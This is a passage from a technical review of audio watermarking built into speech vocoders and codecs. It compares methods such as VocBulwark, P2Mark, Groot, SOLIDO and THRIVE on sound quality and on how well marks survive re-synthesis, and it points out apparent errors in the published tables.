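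If the tests used the same procedure, the vocoder also received information about the recording that it would lack in normal use. That could explain why PriorGrad's marked speech had a PESQ of 2.39 against the recordings on LibriSpeech, while its unmarked speech had only 1.97. Extra training could also explain the higher score. A test on text without recordings, with a different message for each clip, would settle both questions.

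## Marking through added modules or the starting noise

Retraining a vocoder to mark its speech changes the weights that produce the speech. Some designers keep the original weights and train something smaller instead. VocBulwark places a small module inside the vocoder, and P2Mark merges one into the weights after training. Groot and SOLIDO put the message into the random noise a diffusion vocoder starts from.

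### VocBulwark's added branch

In VocBulwark, Liu and colleagues work on the vocoder's hidden features, the numbers that one layer passes to the next. Let $h$ be these features, with $C$ numbers for each of $T$ points in time. A small network turns the payload into a list $u$ of $C$ numbers, the same size as the features at one point in time. The module copies $u$ to all $T$ points, joins the copies to $h$ and passes both through three convolution layers. It then adds the result to the original features:

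$$\hat h=h+f_0\big(f_2(f_1([u,h]))\big)$$

Here $f_1$ combines and compresses the joined features, and $f_2$ mixes neighbouring points in time. All the weights of $f_0$ are zero when training starts, so at first the branch adds nothing and the speech is unchanged.

Training can still start from zero. Suppose the branch's output were $zv$, with $z=0$ and $v=2$. Changing $v$ has no effect while $z$ is zero, but raising $z$ to 0.1 raises the output to 0.2. The training program therefore adjusts $z$ first, after which changing $v$ also affects the output.

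In HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN, the module comes after the first layer that stretches the Mel-spectrogram towards the length of the waveform. In DiffWave, Liu and colleagues put modules into the last five layers of the denoising network and switch them on only for the second-to-last denoising step. Leaving them off for the final step should limit the audible effect.

Because every point in time receives the whole payload, the extractor can read it from a fragment of speech. It runs three groups of filters of different widths over the waveform, then takes averages and maxima over time, so it accepts clips of any length. Accuracy stayed above 90% for the diffusion vocoders with 70% of a one-second clip removed, and for HiFi-GAN and BigVGAN with 80% removed. Liu and colleagues also tested replacing the copying step with layers that give each point in time its own values. The extractor then still recovered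 99.9% of the bits from intact clips, but only about 69% after cropping or a change of length.

The extraction loss keeps a weight of 1, while the weight of the quality losses rises from 0.1 to 0.2 when average accuracy reaches 90%, and to 0.5 at 95%. Without this schedule, accuracy on DiffWave ended at 68.4%, which leaves at most about 10 reliable bits out of 100 by the error-correction formula used for MelShield. Although the mark carried so little information, PESQ still fell from 3.51 for unmarked DiffWave to 3.41, more than half of the full system's drop to 3.34.

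### Quality on three datasets

Liu and colleagues trained the modules on LJSpeech and also tested them on two multi-speaker datasets, LibriTTS (English) and AiShell3 (Mandarin). The table gives PESQ scores against the recording, without the mark and with a mark carrying 100 bits per second.

| Vocoder | LJSpeech | LibriTTS | AiShell3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiFi-GAN | 3.66 → 2.88 | 2.42 → 2.21 | 2.59 → 2.17 |
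| DiffWave | 3.51 → 3.34 | 2.64 → 2.51 | 2.32 → 2.19 |
| BigVGAN | 3.34 → 3.49 | 3.62 → 3.58 | 3.46 → 3.43 |

With HiFi-GAN's bit accuracy of 99.9% on LJSpeech, about 90% of clips would yield all 100 bits correctly if the errors are independent.

Liu and colleagues argue that working from a Mel-spectrogram "significantly narrows the margin for imperceptible embedding" compared with image generators, which work in a learned compressed space. Their experiments do not test this, because all their vocoders take Mel-spectrograms. But the Mel-spectrogram alone can't determine how much a mark degrades the speech, since HiFi-GAN lost 0.78 points and DiffWave lost 0.17 with the same payload and dataset.

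They also raised the payload to 2,000 bits per second, which they regard as the upper limit. DiffWave's accuracy stayed above 99%, while SSIM fell from about 0.85 to 0.80. But at 1,000 and 2,000 bits, they accepted lower quality in training to improve extraction. This explains why DiffWave's accuracy under strong noise was higher at 1,000 bits (95.8%) than at 500 (93.3%). The figures therefore do not show how a larger payload affects accuracy when quality stays the same.

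### Why frozen weights can still sound worse

Liu and colleagues freeze the weights to preserve sound quality, but HiFi-GAN's lower score shows that freezing does not guarantee it. The frozen layers after the module receive features that differ from those in training, and these layers can amplify a small change on its way to the waveform.

The difference between adding a module and changing the weights may also be smaller than it seems. The description of VocBulwark mentions no activation functions between the three convolutions. Without these nonlinear steps, the whole branch is linear. It can then be written as $Qh+Pu$, where $Q$ and $P$ stand for its combined weights. In HiFi-GAN, the layer just before the module is itself a convolution, with output $h=Ux+b$ for an input $x$, so

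$$\hat h=(I+Q)Ux+(I+Q)b+Pu$$

An engineer could replace the module with a layer that has weights $(I+Q)U$ and constant $(I+Q)b+Pu$, and get the same speech. But the vocoder would then have changed weights, which Liu and colleagues set out to avoid.

In this linear case, the message's contribution, $Pu$, would also be the same in a vowel, an "s" and a pause. Only the later, frozen layers could adapt it to the speech, and they weren't trained to do that.

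Freezing the original vocoder guarantees that the operator can restore it unchanged by switching off the added module. This helps a company that runs the vocoder on its own servers, but if the model is published, anyone can remove the mark by skipping the module.

### When the score rises after marking

BigVGAN's PESQ rises on LJSpeech but falls slightly on the other two datasets, most likely because training on LJSpeech adapted BigVGAN to that speaker's voice, which improved the speech more than the mark damaged it. BigVGAN also had unusual room to improve, since its unmarked speech scored below HiFi-GAN's here but well above it in the earlier comparison of vocoders.

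DNSMOS, a predicted quality score, rose by about 0.16 on all three datasets, so marked BigVGAN speech may sound slightly cleaner even where it matches the recording less well.

Researchers could separate the two effects by training the same module with only the quality losses and no message, then comparing its score with that of the marked version. If the version without a message reached 3.70 on LJSpeech, for example, the mark would have lowered the score by 0.21 points, even though the published figures show a gain of 0.15. For HiFi-GAN, the same control could show whether the drop in score comes from the message or from adding the module at all.

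### Errors in VocBulwark's tables

Some figures in the VocBulwark paper are almost certainly wrong. The marked versions of DiffWave and PriorGrad have the same PESQ, STOI, SSIM, DNSMOS and bit accuracy to four decimal places. On LibriTTS, all 14 results for common distortions and changes of length agree to within 0.0002. The two vocoders start from different kinds of noise, so such close agreement is very unlikely. Perhaps the researchers tested one model twice by mistake. Until they explain the match, the PriorGrad results should not count as separate evidence.

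HiFi-GAN's results after MP3 and Opus compression repeat six results from the table of common distortions, in the same order:

| Common distortion | Compression | Accuracy given for both |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 5 dB weaker than the speech | MP3, 16 kbit/s | 90.76% |
| Noise, 10 dB weaker | MP3, 32 kbit/s | 98.56% |
| Noise, 15 dB weaker | MP3, 64 kbit/s | 99.16% |
| Noise, 20 dB weaker | Opus, 16 kbit/s | 99.65% |
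| Low-pass filter at 3,000 hertz | Opus, 32 kbit/s | 99.75% |
| Band-pass filter, 300 to 8,000 hertz | Opus, 64 kbit/s | 90.29% |

The compression results are also implausible, since they would mean that Opus does more damage at 64 kilobits per second than at 16. Someone probably copied the wrong row. The true values may well be good, because the HiFi-GAN version, carrying 500 bits per second, recovered at least 99.8% of the payload after compression at every MP3 and Opus setting.

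BigVGAN's results on AiShell3 have a similar problem. Twelve of the 14 values for common distortions and changes of length are identical to those on LJSpeech, so they don't show how well the mark survives in Mandarin speech.

None of these errors directly affects the PESQ scores for HiFi-GAN, DiffWave and BigVGAN, but they are a reason for someone else to repeat the measurements. Liu and colleagues posted the paper on 30 January 2026, and its submission history listed no revision as of early February. No later correction is known.

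### P2Mark: a module merged into the weights

P2Mark addresses the weakness of removable modules. It builds on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a common way to adjust a large network by training few parameters. For a layer with a $d\times k$ weight matrix $W_0$, LoRA keeps $W_0$ fixed and adds to it the product of two thin trained matrices, $B$ ($d\times r$) and $A$ ($r\times k$). With $d=k=256$ and $r=4$, LoRA trains 2,048 parameters instead of 65,536.

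*P2Mark* inserts a diagonal matrix $S$ between the two, and the message sets its entries:

$$W=W_0+BSA,\qquad S=\mathrm{diag}\Big(\mathbf 1+\frac{1}{\sqrt L}\sum_{i:\,m_i=1}e_i\Big)$$

Each bit $m_i$ of the $L$-bit message has its own trained list $e_i$ of $r$ numbers, and only the lists for bits equal to 1 contribute to the diagonal of $S$. For example, if $L=4$, $r=2$ and the message is 1010, with $e_1=(0.6,-0.2)$ and $e_3=(-0.2,0.8)$, the two lists add up to (0.4, 0.6). Half of that is (0.2, 0.3), and adding 1 to each number gives the diagonal of $S$, (1.2, 1.3).

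During training, each batch of clips gets a new random message. Afterwards, the developer picks a message, computes $W$ and publishes only $W$. Making another copy with a different message takes a few matrix multiplications and no retraining. The published model contains no separate watermarking step that a user could delete.

*P2Mark* also has a way of handling the conflict between the extraction and quality losses. Each loss yields a gradient, a list of numbers that tells the training program how to adjust the weights. If the quality gradient $g_q$ points partly against the extraction gradient $g_e$, the program removes the opposing part:

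$$\tilde g_q=g_q-\frac{g_q\cdot g_e}{g_e\cdot g_e}\,g_e$$

With $g_e=(1,0)$ and $g_q=(-1,1)$, the corrected gradient is $(0,1)$, so the speech can still improve in the second direction without undoing progress on the mark. With 32 bits, leaving out this correction lowered PESQ from 3.04 to 2.94 and accuracy from 100% to 97%.

The tests used HiFi-GAN on LibriTTS clips of 1 to 10 seconds, with PESQ measured against the recordings. Unmarked speech scored 3.25 and P2Mark's speech, with 16 bits, 3.21. On the same vocoder's speech, AudioSeal scored 3.17 and WavMark 3.09. This compares in-generation and post-hoc marks more fairly than VocBulwark does, because every method starts from the same HiFi-GAN. But measuring PESQ against the recording hides much of a mark's effect, so these small differences don't establish a ranking or show that the mark is inaudible.

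The payload is also small, since 16 bits in a clip of up to ten seconds can mean less than two bits per second. Raising it to 32 bits increased the PESQ loss from 0.04 to 0.21, and at 64 bits training had difficulty converging. VocBulwark's much larger payloads suggest that this limit comes from P2Mark's design rather than from the Mel-spectrogram. In each layer, P2Mark passes the whole message through $r$ scaling factors. Its extractor also takes a Mel-spectrogram computed from the speech, so the mark has to change the Mel values, while VocBulwark's extractor takes the waveform and can also use the phase.

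P2Mark's training included no simulated distortions. The mark survived MP3 and AAC compression at 128 kilobits per second with at least 98% accuracy, but white noise reduced accuracy to 60%. A low-pass filter at 500 hertz reduced it to 50%, while a high-pass filter at 1,500 hertz left it at 99%, so most of the mark must lie at higher frequencies. The low-pass result counts less against P2Mark because the filter also removes much of what makes speech intelligible, and because AudioSeal and WavMark failed the same test.

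Merging the mark into the weights does not make it impossible to remove, even for users who have no unmarked copy of the vocoder. Two buyers with different messages could average their weights, which gives

$$W_0+B\,\frac{S_1+S_2}{2}\,A$$

Where their messages differ, only half of the list $e_i$ remains, and the extractor may read either value. The method in *P2Mark* is meant to stop people who have the weights, but the paper leaves their attacks to future work.

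### Groot: a message in place of the noise

Liu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *GROOT*, leave all of a diffusion vocoder's weights alone and change its starting point. An encoder $E$ turns the message $m$ into a list of numbers as long as the waveform. During training, the vocoder starts from the sum of ordinary noise $\varepsilon$ and the encoded message, but when it generates speech for use, the encoded message replaces the noise entirely:

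$$x_T=\varepsilon+E(m)\ \text{ in training},\qquad x_T=E(m)\ \text{ in use}$$

A second network, the decoder, extracts the message from the finished speech. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together, using an extraction loss and two losses that compare spectrograms.

Liu and colleagues say that the encoded message has the same bell-curve distribution as ordinary noise, but none of the losses enforces this. If $E(m)$ did have that distribution, the sum in training would be about 1.4 times as strong as the noise the vocoder expects. The description also implies that the encoder's last step sets negative numbers to zero, in which case its output can't follow a bell curve. A given message always produces the same starting point, so a user with a fixed number would start every clip of the same length from identical noise. The clips would still differ because DiffWave adds fresh noise at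 each later step.

In the Groot paper, PESQ on DiffWave is 3.39 for speech marked at 100 bits per second and 3.51 for unmarked speech. The 3.39 compares marked speech with unmarked speech, whereas the 3.51 compares unmarked speech with the recording, so the difference of 0.12 doesn't measure the quality lost to the watermark. VocBulwark's table shows the same two scores. Its PESQ for Groot matches the original to four decimal places, although the other measures differ, so Liu and colleagues probably copied that score, which has a different reference from the 3.51.

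The score of 3.39 is hard to interpret without a score for two unmarked runs started from different noise, because much of the gap may be random variation, as with MelShield on DiffWave.

Groot's audio quality barely depends on the payload, unlike MelShield's. As the payload increased from 100 to 2,000 bits per second, PESQ on DiffWave stayed between 3.34 and 3.43, and accuracy between 99.1% and 99.8%. One would expect this if the message selects among waveforms that the vocoder could have produced anyway, because a longer message would then add more waveforms to choose from without disturbing the audio more.

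PriorGrad is a counterexample. Its unmarked speech scored 3.89 against the recordings, but speech marked with 100 bits scored only 2.62 against the unmarked speech. PriorGrad normally starts from noise shaped by the Mel-spectrogram. Groot's encoder receives only the message, so it can't reproduce that shape, which may explain the low score.

Groot's mark withstood some distortions, even though its training included none. In VocBulwark's tests, its accuracy was 99.1% with noise only 5 dB weaker than the speech, but fell to 76% after a high-pass filter at 1,000 hertz and to between 74% and 76% after MP3 compression.

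### SOLIDO: adapting the vocoder to the marked noise

Li, Liu and Lin (2025) combine Groot's idea with LoRA in *SOLIDO*. They add the encoded message to ordinary noise, both in training and in use, so that two clips with the same message start from different points. This input differs from what the vocoder was trained on, so they add LoRA matrices to its last five convolution layers and train the matrices on the marked input. The matrices contain 3,840 parameters. Including the encoder and decoder, SOLIDO trains 2.5 million parameters, compared with Groot's 250 million.

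The SOLIDO paper gives PESQ for recordings against unmarked speech, recordings against marked speech, and unmarked against marked speech. Few papers give all three. These are the results on LJSpeech.

| Vocoder | Unmarked vs recording | Marked vs recording | Marked vs unmarked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffWave | 3.51 | 3.41 | 3.21 |
| PriorGrad | 3.22 | 3.33 | 3.43 |

The mark lowers DiffWave's score against the recording by 0.11 points. The lower score against the unmarked speech is probably due to random variation between runs. PriorGrad's score against the recording rises, as BigVGAN's did with VocBulwark, and the extra training is again a likely reason.

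Li and colleagues' comparison of methods lists SOLIDO at 3.41 and Groot at 3.39, but SOLIDO's score uses the recording as its reference, while Groot's uses the unmarked speech. When both are scored against unmarked speech, SOLIDO gets 3.21, below Groot's 3.39. The LoRA matrices greatly reduce training, but these figures don't show that they improve the sound on DiffWave. Any ranking is also uncertain because the comparison lists a payload for every method except SOLIDO.

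PriorGrad's results are even harder to compare. Its unmarked speech scored 3.89 on LJSpeech in the Groot paper, 3.22 in the SOLIDO paper and 3.52 in the VocBulwark paper, even though Weizhi Liu and Yue Li worked on all three and DiffWave scored 3.51 in each.

### Choosing noise without changing its distribution

An embedder can also use the method described earlier for WaveGlow, which uses encrypted message bits to set the signs of the noise values without changing the values' distribution. Suppose the message is 1100 and a secret key supplies the random bits 0101. The embedder flips each message bit where the key has a 1, which gives 1001. It then draws four noise values and keeps only their sizes, 0.3, 1.2, 0.7 and 0.1. A 1 makes the value positive and a 0 makes it negative, so the vocoder receives +0.3, −1.2, −0.7 and +0.1. A receiver who can recover the noise reads the signs as 1001 and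 applies the key again to get 1100.

Steganography aims to hide the fact that a message exists. In 2021, Chen and colleagues published a distribution-preserving steganography method for speech synthesis. Liu and colleagues write that it uses adaptive arithmetic decoding and, in the VocBulwark paper, that it works with WaveNet and WaveGlow.

The general principle is easiest to see with WaveNet, which computes a probability for every possible value of the next sample and then draws one at random. Arithmetic decoding uses the encrypted message to choose the value instead. If the message begins with 1011, it is read as the binary fraction 0.1011, which is 0.6875 in decimal. Suppose the next sample can be −1, 0 or +1, with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. These probabilities divide the range from 0 to 1 into three parts, and 0.6875 falls in the middle one, between 0.25 and 0.75, so the sample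 is 0.

The embedder now divides that middle part in the same way for the next sample. If the new probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, the top quarter runs from 0.625 to 0.75. It contains the message, 0.6875, so the next sample is +1. A receiver with the same WaveNet and Mel-spectrogram can compute the same probabilities and work out that the message lies between 0.625 and 0.75. All binary fractions in that range begin with 101, so the two samples carry three bits. Because the encrypted message looks random, each sample value still occurs with the probability WaveNet assigns it.

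Chen and colleagues' distribution-preserving method produces marked speech that no listening test or detector can tell from the vocoder's ordinary speech without the key. Groot doesn't guarantee this, but its trained decoder can read the message from damaged speech. Liu and colleagues point out that the earlier steganographic methods assume a lossless channel. In the example above, a receiver who misread the first sample as +1 would decode the wrong bits from then on, because WaveNet's later probabilities depend on the earlier samples.

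Repeating each bit in many places would make the sign method more durable, and the guarantee would still hold as long as the key flips the copies at random so that no pattern shows. With 27 bits and 22,050 noise values per second, each bit gets about 816 values. Even if the receiver recovers only 55% of the signs correctly, a majority vote would read each bit correctly 99.8% of the time, provided the errors are independent. About 94% of one-second clips would then yield the whole account number. Each clip needs fresh key bits, or two clips with the same message would share the same pattern of signs.

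Recovering the starting noise is the difficult part. WaveGlow can run backwards, but DiffWave adds new noise at every step, which makes the starting noise harder to infer from the speech. A designer could sample without the added noise, then estimate the starting noise from the speech and its Mel-spectrogram. None of the watermarking papers discussed here tests how many signs would survive compression or background noise.

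HiFi-GAN can't use any of these methods because it has no random input to sample. Adding one would require retraining the generator to use the noise.

A speech system that contains HiFi-GAN may still have random choices before the vocoder. In GradTTS, for example, the noise from which the model generates a Mel-spectrogram could be chosen to encode a message, and the result would be as natural as its other Mel-spectrograms. The receiver would have to work back from the audio to the Mel-spectrogram and then to the noise, but much of the information would reach the audio because HiFi-GAN follows its input closely.

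## What survives when another model rebuilds the speech

A watermark in a vocoder's output may later pass through a second model. Voice calls, online meetings and social media platforms widely use denoisers, neural codecs and vocoders, according to *Feature-Aligned Speech Watermarking for Robustness to Reconstruction Distortions*. Vocoders and neural codecs discard the waveform and build a new one from a compact description. This re-synthesis is harder for a watermark to survive than noise or MP3 compression, because anything missing from the description is lost.

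### The durability dilemma

Lin, Yang and colleagues, in *Defend for Self-Vocoding*, write re-synthesis by a vocoder as

$$y=V\big(\mathrm{Mel}(x_w)\big)$$

where $x_w$ is the marked speech, $V$ the second vocoder and $y$ the rebuilt speech. The second vocoder receives neither the phase nor the detail within bands. If two waveforms have the same Mel-spectrogram, HiFi-GAN turns both into the same speech, so a mark that exists only in those details disappears. A vocoder with a random input adds fresh noise, which contains nothing about the mark either. For a message $m$, this gives a limit:

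$$I(m;y)\le I\big(m;\mathrm{Mel}(x_w)\big)$$

Here $I$ is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. No extractor can recover more information about the message from the rebuilt speech than the Mel-spectrogram contained.

A mark in the Mel values can survive because the second vocoder reproduces its input, but these values describe most of what listeners hear. The designer therefore has to choose between putting the mark in details that are easily lost and putting it in values where a strong mark is audible.

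Neither side of the dilemma always holds. The second vocoder may use different Mel bands, so a detail that one set of filters misses can affect another. In the earlier example, one tone at 7,140 hertz and a pair at 7,080 and 7,200 hertz had nearly the same Mel values because 7,140 hertz lay halfway between two filters. If a filter of the same width peaks at 7,140 hertz instead, the single tone gives a value of 2 and the pair gives 1.57, a difference of 2.1 dB.

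A faint mark in the Mel values can also survive if each bit is repeated across many cells. Suppose the mark changes every value by 0.06, the half decibel estimated earlier for a vowel, and each of two vocoders adds an independent error that averages 0.22. If one second of speech carries 16 bits, each bit has about 430 cells. An extractor that has the original Mel-spectrogram would then read a bit correctly 99.9% of the time. Because frames overlap, perhaps only a quarter of the cells are independent, which would reduce this to 94%. Results for GAMW, which marks the Mel values, offer some support. Zhang and colleagues report that after the neural codec EnCodec rebuilt the marked speech, the extractor recovered 96.7% of a 16-bit payload on CosyVoice2 and 94.2% on GLM-TTS.

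### Simple patterns in seven models

In the THRIVE paper from October 2026, Liu and colleagues tested which kinds of change survive. They added five patterns to 20 one-second clips. Three were ripples in the low, middle or high Mel bands, and two were slow changes in loudness, at 5 and 10 cycles per second. Every pattern had 2% of the speech's amplitude. Liu and colleagues ran each clip through seven models, with and without the pattern, and compared the difference before ($u$) and after ($v$):

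$$\mathrm{Align}=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

A value of 1 means the pattern kept its shape, and 0 means nothing recognisable remained. In the Mel-spectrogram, the ripples averaged 0.25 to 0.31 after three neural codecs and about 0.66 to 0.73 after two vocoders. The slower loudness change averaged 0.36 after the codecs and 0.83 after the vocoders.

Liu and colleagues conclude that no single carrier (the feature of the speech that holds the mark) remains reliable across all the models. DiffWave preserved the five patterns about equally well, with values between 0.65 and 0.69, while HiFi-GAN preserved the two loudness changes much better than the ripples. However, the slower loudness change did better on average than any ripple with each of the three kinds of model (codecs, vocoders and speech enhancers). Durability therefore varies greatly, but one carrier could still usually be the best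 choice.

The loudness changes also weaken the dilemma. At 2% of the speech's amplitude, the level rises and falls by only about a quarter of a decibel, well below the thresholds for steady changes given earlier, yet the slower pattern scored 0.97 after HiFi-GAN. A change in the Mel values can therefore be too small to hear and still pass through a vocoder almost intact. However, a pattern of five cycles per second can carry only a few bits. An extractor would also have to find it without the unmarked clip, and the loudness of ordinary speech varies by far more than a quarter of a decibel.

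### Eight systems after re-synthesis

Liu and colleagues then compared complete watermarking systems on LJSpeech. The table below gives the detection rate when the extractor wrongly accepts 1% of unmarked clips. The number of reliable bits comes from the error-correction formula used earlier for MelShield. The last two columns give the average bit accuracy over seven vocoders, including HiFi-GAN, and over five codec-based models.

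| System | Payload | Accuracy, HiFi-GAN | Detected, HiFi-GAN | Reliable bits, at most | Accuracy, vocoders | Accuracy, codecs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AudioSeal | 16 bits | 50.6% | 0.2% | below 1 | 51.2% | 50.7% |
| WavMark | 32 bits | 50.9% | 0.5% | below 1 | 50.1% | 50.2% |
| HiFi-GANw | 20 bits | 54.4% | 1.7% | below 1 | 52.7% | 55.6% |
| RIWF | 16 bits | 54.8% | 0.6% | below 1 | 60.1% | 71.5% |
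| Groot | 100 bits | 72.5% | 98.6% | 15 | 73.0% | 87.5% |
| Timbre | 100 bits | 81.6% | 100% | 31 | 81.8% | 55.7% |
| THRIVE on Dots.tts | 16 bits | 76.9% | 24.8% | 4 | 87.3% | 88.1% |
| THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS | 16 bits | 86.0% | 60.6% | 7 | 90.6% | 81.8% |

After HiFi-GAN rebuilds the speech, THRIVE on Qwen3-TTS has the highest bit accuracy, but Timbre and Groot have much higher detection rates because their 100-bit marks need a smaller share of correct bits to count as detected. Of the eight systems, only Timbre retains enough information to carry the 27 bits needed to give each of a hundred million accounts its own number.

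Liu and colleagues probably calculated the detection rates from average bit accuracy instead of counting detected clips. If errors are independent, a 16-bit mark with 86.0% accuracy has at least the 14 correct bits needed for detection in 60.7% of clips, and the paper gives 60.6%. The other HiFi-GAN rates match the same calculation. The true rates could be higher or lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult clips.

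The vocoder averages also need some caution. For every system, the results after DiffWave and PriorGrad differ by less than half a percentage point, which is unlikely for two such different vocoders. The VocBulwark paper, from some of the same researchers, has a similar problem with the same pair.

Liu and colleagues also tried to identify the user by finding the closest match among 10,000 identifiers. With THRIVE, they found the right user in an average of 39.4% of clips on Qwen3-TTS and 26.6% on Dots.tts across all the models that rebuild speech. Both figures were above 93% after ordinary processing such as filtering. A rough calculation suggests that Timbre would do much better after HiFi-GAN, because about 82 of its 100 bits would match the right identifier, while the best of 10,000 random identifiers would match about 69.

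AudioSeal's results fit the dilemma well. Its accuracy was at chance after every vocoder but at least 99.8% after two neural speech enhancers, FRCRN and Demucs, so passing speech through a neural network does not by itself destroy the mark. Details that a Mel-spectrogram leaves out can pass through these enhancers because each receives either the whole waveform or a spectrogram that includes the phase.

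Timbre marks the magnitudes of the full spectrogram and repeats the same pattern over time, so the mark also shows up in the Mel values. It was trained on speech rebuilt from Mel-spectrograms with the Griffin-Lim algorithm. This probably explains why it survives vocoders but not codecs. Groot, which puts the message in a diffusion vocoder's starting noise, survives codecs but not vocoders.

### How THRIVE works and what it costs

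THRIVE marks autoregressive speech models, which generate speech step by step, rather than vocoders. Qwen3-TTS produces discrete codec tokens, Dots.tts produces continuous acoustic features, and a decoder turns either into a waveform. THRIVE leaves the tokens or features unchanged and marks only the decoder, so the table compares methods that start from different speech.

The message enters the decoder in two ways. One adds a small pattern to the hidden features at two stages. The other uses low-rank matrices $A$ and $B$, much as P2Mark does, to adjust dozens of layers. If $W$ stands for a layer's frozen weights and $h$ for its input, the layer's output becomes

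$$Wh+B\big[u\odot(Ah)\big],\qquad u=2\Big(\mathbf 1+\frac{0.9}{\sqrt L}\,P\bar w\Big)$$

The list $\bar w$ contains the message bits, encrypted with a secret key and written as +1 and −1. The trained matrix $P$ converts them into 64 scaling factors, and $L$ is the payload length. Unlike P2Mark, THRIVE does not merge the message into fixed weights, so a service can supply a new message for each request.

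The extractor has two networks, one for the waveform and one for the Mel-spectrogram. For each bit $i$, a selector estimates how reliable each network is and takes the difference $d_i$, Mel minus waveform. It uses the Mel network's answer if

$$d_i+\tfrac12\bar d>0$$

where $\bar d$ is the average difference over all the bits. For example, if the waveform network looks slightly better for one bit ($d_i=-0.2$), but the Mel network looks better overall ($\bar d=0.6$), the sum is 0.1 and the selector uses the Mel network.

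During training, a program smooths, rounds or partly removes the spectrogram to imitate what other models do to speech. It sometimes uses EnCodec or rebuilds the speech from its Mel-spectrogram with Griffin-Lim. Training used none of the seven test vocoders, so the test results show how well THRIVE works with unfamiliar models.

Liu and colleagues removed parts of the system on Qwen3-TTS to measure their effects.

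| Version | PESQ | NISQA | Accuracy, undistorted | Accuracy, codecs | Accuracy, vocoders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 3.57 | 2.81 | 99.9% | 81.8% | 90.6% |
| Without the added pattern | 3.76 | 3.31 | 99.9% | 67.5% | 67.4% |
| Waveform extractor only | 3.81 | 3.28 | 100% | 65.7% | 77.1% |
| Mel extractor only | 3.41 | 3.32 | 93.8% | 87.3% | 77.1% |

In this test, adding the pattern to the hidden features improved accuracy after vocoders rebuilt the speech by 23 percentage points, but lowered two quality scores, PESQ by 0.19 and NISQA, which is a predicted score, by half a point.

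The last two rows are close to a direct test of the dilemma. An extractor that reads only the Mel-spectrogram forces the mark into the Mel values, while one that reads the waveform can also use the other details. As expected, the Mel version survives codecs better and has a lower PESQ. It should also survive vocoders better, but the two versions are equally accurate after vocoding. The Mel version already misreads 6% of the bits in undistorted speech, which may offset any advantage against vocoders.

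### Reading a distorted mark

Published accuracy figures for Timbre vary widely after HiFi-GAN rebuilds the speech. The THRIVE paper reports 82% with 100 bits. For a 10-bit version, the feature-aligned watermarking paper reports 92%, and Lin and colleagues report 68%. DiffWave damaged Timbre's mark more than HiFi-GAN did in the THRIVE paper, but much less in the tests by Lin and colleagues. Differences in vocoder version, speech dataset and payload could all contribute, so a single figure for one vocoder is weak evidence about a watermarking method.

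Lin and colleagues, who presented their work at Interspeech 2025, left Timbre's embedder unchanged and improved the extraction. They trained a network to turn the spectrogram of rebuilt speech back into that of the original marked speech, and passed the result to Timbre's existing decoder. For a spectrogram $X'$ and its rebuilt version $X'_V$, the network $G$ minimises the average of

$$\big\|X'-G(X'_V)\big\|_1$$

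Training used four vocoders: WaveRNN, WaveFlow, HiFi-GAN and DiffWave. Bit accuracy after HiFi-GAN rebuilt the speech rose from 67.8% to 98.8%. When Lin and colleagues retrained only the decoder, it reached 85.7%. If errors are independent, the share of clips with all 10 bits correct would rise from 2% to 88%.

This improvement did not reduce sound quality, because the marked speech stayed the same. It also shows that much of the mark had survived in a form the original decoder could not read. Lin and colleagues say that the vocoders distort the mark and spread it across the spectrogram without fully erasing it. Accuracy after re-synthesis can therefore be low because the extractor is unsuitable, even though the rebuilt speech still contains the message.

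The repair worked less well for vocoders absent from training. Accuracy rose from 72.8% to 78.7% for CARGAN and from 76.0% to 85.9% for iSTFTNet. At 78.7% accuracy, only about 9% of clips would yield all 10 bits correctly. A service can retrain its extractor as new vocoders appear, even for speech it has already released, but this won't help if the Mel-spectrogram fed to the second vocoder doesn't contain the mark.

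### A mark that resembles speech

Feature-aligned watermarking makes the mark stronger but more like the speech that hides it. The encoder of a neural codec first turns the speech into hidden features. A small network adds the message, and the codec's decoder generates a speech-like copy. A second network then mixes the spectrograms of the copy, $s'$, and the original, $s$:

$$s_w=a\,s'+(1-a)\,s$$

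The weight $a$ varies with time and frequency. One training loss favors placing the mark in frames that contain speech. Without this loss, average accuracy across all distortions fell from 98% to 84%, and PESQ from 3.03 to 1.89, so keeping the mark out of pauses improved both durability and quality.

The test used 600 clips and 16-bit watermarks. Accuracy was 99% after HiFi-GAN, which was not used in training, rebuilt the speech, and averaged 97% across six models that rebuild or denoise speech. In the same test, *WMCodec* (Zhou, 2024), a neural codec trained together with a watermark, reached 77% after HiFi-GAN.

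A watermark can point to the wrong source even when the decoder recovers most of its bits. Timbre recovered 92% of its 10 bits after HiFi-GAN rebuilt the speech, but 48% of the decoded messages were closer to another message in the test set than to the right one. This happened to only 1% of messages with feature-aligned watermarking, because its accuracy was higher and its 16-bit messages usually differ from one another in more places.

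The marked speech had a computed PESQ quality score of 3.03, compared with 4.37 for AudioSeal, but its ViSQOL score was 4.44 out of 5, second only to AudioSeal. The difference between the marked and original waveforms was about 12 dB weaker than the speech and had about six times the amplitude of AudioSeal's. Even so, the 20 listeners in the ABX test found the mark about as hard to notice as AudioSeal's.

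The result is strong evidence that a durable mark doesn't have to be obvious, because a change that follows the speech can be much larger than added noise before people notice it. But listeners gave only about 200 answers per method. Even if exactly half were correct, they could have heard the mark in up to 14% of trials. The method also adds its mark to finished speech, so the result doesn't show that a vocoder could produce such a mark equally well.

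### Marks in codec latents

Neural codecs create a similar dilemma. Instead of a Mel-spectrogram, a codec uses latents, lists of numbers that its encoder learns to compute from short frames. It rounds these to a limited set of values, and the decoder rebuilds the speech. In July 2026, Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Codec-Internal Latent Audio Watermarking for Neural Codec Robustness*, tested a mark in such latents. Their system encodes finished speech into latents $z$, adds a small change $\Delta$ that depends on the message, and decodes the sum:

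$$x_w=G(z+\alpha\Delta)$$

Here $G$ is the decoder and $\alpha$ controls the strength. The payload was 32 bits in clips of up to 2.5 seconds. The three versions differ in how much their training used EnCodec at 24 kHz.

| Training | PESQ | Accuracy, undistorted | Accuracy after EnCodec | Reliable bits after EnCodec, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 3.73 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 8 |
| Focused on EnCodec | 3.51 | 100% | 95.6% | 24 |
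| More frequent EnCodec | 3.43 | 100% | 97.1% | 26 |

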